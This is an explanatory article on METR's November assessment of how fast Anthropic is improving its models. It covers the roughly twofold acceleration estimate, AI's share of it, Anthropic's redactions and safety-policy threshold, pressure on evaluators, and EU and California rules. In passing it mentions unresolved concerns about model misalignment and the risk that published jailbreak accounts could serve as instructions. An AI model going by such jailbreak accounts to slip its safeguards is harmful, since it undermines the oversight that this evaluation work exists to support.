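METR published its assessment of Anthropic's research on 5 November. The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews with Anthropic staff and reviewed data on benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse the data.

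*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of what it saw, which includes measurements from different stages of training and forecasts for a future model. METR called this access unprecedented. However, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that Anthropic could turn down individual requests, and that METR neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models itself. METR therefore relied on scores that Anthropic had measured. The spring pilot gave METR better evidence in that respect, because METR could run its own tests on the companies' internal models.

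Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The conclusion applies only to well-specified tasks, which have clear instructions and gradable results. The public evidence for it comes mainly from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Analysis | Rate of improvement compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
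|---|---|
| METR's main analysis of the index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the index | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With other developers' models included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it |

At 1.9 times its old rate of progress, Anthropic would have advanced as far in one year as it previously did in almost two, whereas at 1.1 times it would have gained only about five weeks' worth of progress.

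The confidence interval understates the uncertainty because it covers only the error in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. The wider range of 1.1 to 2.9 comes from varying the assumed distribution of question difficulty, and METR said most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. METR offered two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would make its later progress look too fast, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

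News summaries often omit such limits. AP (2026) introduced the finding by saying that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, without mentioning that the finding was limited to well-specified tasks.

Internal access changed the interpretation of the trend more than the number. Anthropic had already published an estimate of about 1.7 times in a system card, and newer internal models raised it to about 1.9, according to Mowshowitz. The unreleased models made a lasting acceleration more plausible. With public models alone, a sceptic could argue that Anthropic had made a single jump when it released Claude Mythos and otherwise kept to its old pace. METR placed each unreleased model on the timeline at the date when most Anthropic employees could use it, which nobody could have done from public announcements.

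### How much of the speed-up came from AI

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but called this figure very uncertain. It thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff did not agree on AI's share. One researcher there told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause.

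METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that it should have given more weight to the compute used for experiments. If AI lets researchers test more ideas, a company has good reason to buy more computing power to test them. Tadepalli uses a simple model of research:

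Rate of progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If AI doubles the effective amount of research labour and the company doubles its research compute to keep up, progress doubles. If the company added no compute, progress would rise by only 46%, because 2^0.55 is about 1.46. By this calculation, AI's direct contribution is a little under half of the extra progress, which is consistent with Tadepalli's conclusion that its share is below 50%.

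The two estimates partly measure different things. If the company bought the extra compute only because AI had made it worth buying, AI could reasonably get some credit for the compute's contribution too. But anyone predicting the effect of a government limit on research compute needs to separate AI's contribution from that of compute, and outsiders can't do so without detailed figures from Anthropic.

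### What Anthropic removed and why

For this assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions and to disclose whether they depended on redacted material. According to Bot Mutiny, METR's table of missing evidence includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR added that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they concealed.

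METR's conclusion is hard to dispute or defend because it is based partly on redacted evidence, which METR found more informative than the 1.9 figure. A critic who shows that the figure is unreliable weakens only the public part of the argument, and a supporter can't cite the redacted part. METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another evaluator might have read the same records and reached a different conclusion.

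Anthropic told METR that it had removed confidential details to avoid helping its competitors move faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, gave the same reason in a post reported by AP and said the details were commercially sensitive. He conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. People who fear a race between developers also have a non-commercial reason to keep such methods secret. But evidence about how AI speeds up research will often show how to speed up research, so the same argument could justify removing almost anything that would let readers check the conclusion.

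The narrower redaction categories that Anthropic announced in October apparently did not apply to this assessment, which had begun two months earlier. They may allow METR to publish more next time, depending largely on how broadly Anthropic interprets categories such as information about model architectures.

Anthropic also influenced what METR investigated. It had planned to let METR check how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable, but it stopped the check partway through, before METR had reached any conclusion. METR told readers about this but, having no legal powers, could do little beyond that.

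### Below two, or about two?

METR's access was most useful in showing how Anthropic had summarised its own evidence. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its work considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa compares this with the private version, which METR had read. There, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

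METR used figures in the private report to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97 times. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than the public statement's "less than two". The public wording accurately described the central estimate, and Anthropic had some grounds for caution. However, 1.97 is within 2% of 2, and METR's later confidence interval was 1.5 to 2.8, so nobody could measure the acceleration precisely enough to say whether it was above or below 2.

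The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at that point. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that Anthropic reaches the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. The acceleration must also be plausibly due to AI automating research, rather than to more compute or other inputs. Anthropic wrote this rule and decides whether its models have met it.

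In early November Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version, concluded from the public report that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. On 10 November Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models rather than its observations of current ones.

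METR's estimate doesn't show whether the observed speed-up alone would have been enough, because METR used a different baseline. It compared recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, part of which may have been unusually slow for Anthropic, so twice that period's rate could be less than twice the fastest sustained rate.

### The staff survey

METR had found problems with Anthropic's evidence before. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued, partly from a survey of how staff used the model, that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. METR thought the survey was weak evidence about the overall risk because it had too few respondents, poorly framed questions and answer options that were too coarse. METR's own research had also shown that people struggle to answer such questions accurately. Anthropic had also counted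 one missing answer as a negative response.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but for other reasons. Its own tests suggested that the model couldn't do research unaided in key fields, and there were no public reports of the model doing so. If METR had relied only on the evidence in Anthropic's report, it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion.

METR published its original review along with a second one that accounted for Anthropic's planned changes, so readers could see METR's criticisms of the first version even if Anthropic later corrected the mistakes. But METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's report relied substantially on non-public evidence, and that METR did not consider whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

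Staff estimates were still hard to interpret in October. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's employees voted with emoji on how much their most capable internal model sped up their own work, and the average speedup was about 12 times. METR treated this as very loose evidence. It is compatible with models improving only twice as fast, because an engineer who writes the code for an experiment in an hour instead of a day may still wait just as long for the chips to run it.

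### Pressure on evaluators

METR has acknowledged that its need for access affects its work. It wrote in the Frontier Risk Report that it depends on "strong working relationships with companies", which influenced its decision to let companies withdraw silently. METR also set a relatively high bar for objecting to redactions and tried not to invite obvious comparisons between companies' capabilities or safety, although readers would probably have found them useful.

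METR sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. Any careful researcher would do the same, but the omissions could bias the report if METR held favourable claims to a lower standard. METR stood by its conclusions, and its openness about these choices helps readers judge them, although METR did not identify the omitted claims.

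In November METR noted that criticising redactions could affect its future access, but it criticised them anyway and wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". In October it had also described the evidence in Anthropic's August report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", where a model pursues goals its developer did not intend.

Two people familiar with negotiations over embedded evaluation told Reuters that, in return for access, Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies worried that evaluators might take trade secrets to competitors. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators work, and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Two days after the Reuters report, Anthropic announced that it would have no veto over METR's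 findings.

Either precaution could make the evaluations less useful. Employees may be less willing to admit a problem to an evaluator if a colleague is watching, which is presumably why the Forum asks in its letter for candid one-to-one conversations. A ban on working at two companies at once would make it harder for one person to compare the companies' practices, and would require more evaluators in a field with few qualified people. But leaks are a real risk, and a company that couldn't guard against them would probably show evaluators less.

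Anthropic's second reason for secrecy is that some safety information would help people misuse its models. For example, an account of how someone got past a model's safeguards could serve as instructions. This is a better reason to remove technical details than to remove a measure of how fast the company's research is advancing.

### Is access enough?

The main argument for embedding evaluators is that outside trackers can't test unreleased models. Such a model may already be helping to build its successor while outsiders are still testing the previous generation. Even a perfect test of every public model would then give an out-of-date picture of what the company can do.

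The title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) sums up the main objection, and the article examines how to ensure that access produces useful results. When Anthropic announced its terms for METR, Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, EconoTimes reported. The November assessment falls short of that standard because, although METR had the expertise, nobody without similar access can repeat its analysis of the redacted data.

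Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that evaluators should publish as much of the underlying evidence as they can. In her view, what AI companies say about the risk of losing control of AI is too vague to verify, so evaluators should focus on producing new evidence. Outsiders would still have to trust evaluators not to lie, but wouldn't have to accept their judgement on difficult scientific questions.

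Cotra expects three benefits. Companies would learn in detail how their competitors handle safety, which they can seldom discuss privately for social and legal reasons. Scientists outside the companies, who have less to gain than employees from faster development, could help set standards. Readers could also tell which evaluators were competent, so it would be harder for a company to get away with choosing a lenient one.

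Cotra considers METR's August investigation of an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face a partial success. METR described its methods but did not publish its prompts or code, yet Cotra thinks a careful reader of the report can interpret the evidence about as well as she can. Readers of the assessment of Anthropic cannot interpret its evidence that well, although enough was public for Cotra to judge Anthropic's threshold and for Tadepalli to challenge the 80% estimate.

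Cotra accepts that evaluators can't publish everything, since they have limited time and must protect companies' intellectual property. If they insisted on publishing more, companies might also admit fewer of them or show them less. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but was willing to accept them if the alternative was no report at all. He also suggests that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic to see the full version.

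The Forum's proposal for temporary redactions would be a less drastic solution. Details of how a company trains its models probably lose much of their commercial value within a year or two, because methods change quickly. If Anthropic released the missing evidence then, outsiders could check METR's judgement, though too late to influence decisions about the models involved.

### What the law requires

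Neither the European Union nor California requires developers to admit embedded evaluators. The EU's AI Act requires the developer of a model with systemic risk to evaluate it, including by trying to make it misbehave, but lets the developer run these tests itself. Developers can follow the EU's voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply with the Act. Those that sign its safety chapter agree to use qualified independent evaluators as well, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough or they have searched and found nobody suitable.

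Since August 2026, the European Commission has had enforcement powers that METR lacks. It can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, require the developer to provide access, including to source code, and fine a developer that refuses. These experts would not depend on the developer's goodwill, but the EU AI Act doesn't guarantee that the public would see their evidence.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, as passed in 2025, mainly requires disclosure. Large developers' published risk plans must explain how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. Their reports on new frontier models must also state how far outside evaluators were involved, though a developer that used none could comply by saying so.

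The California Act also lets developers protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security by redacting the documents they must publish. They must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years.
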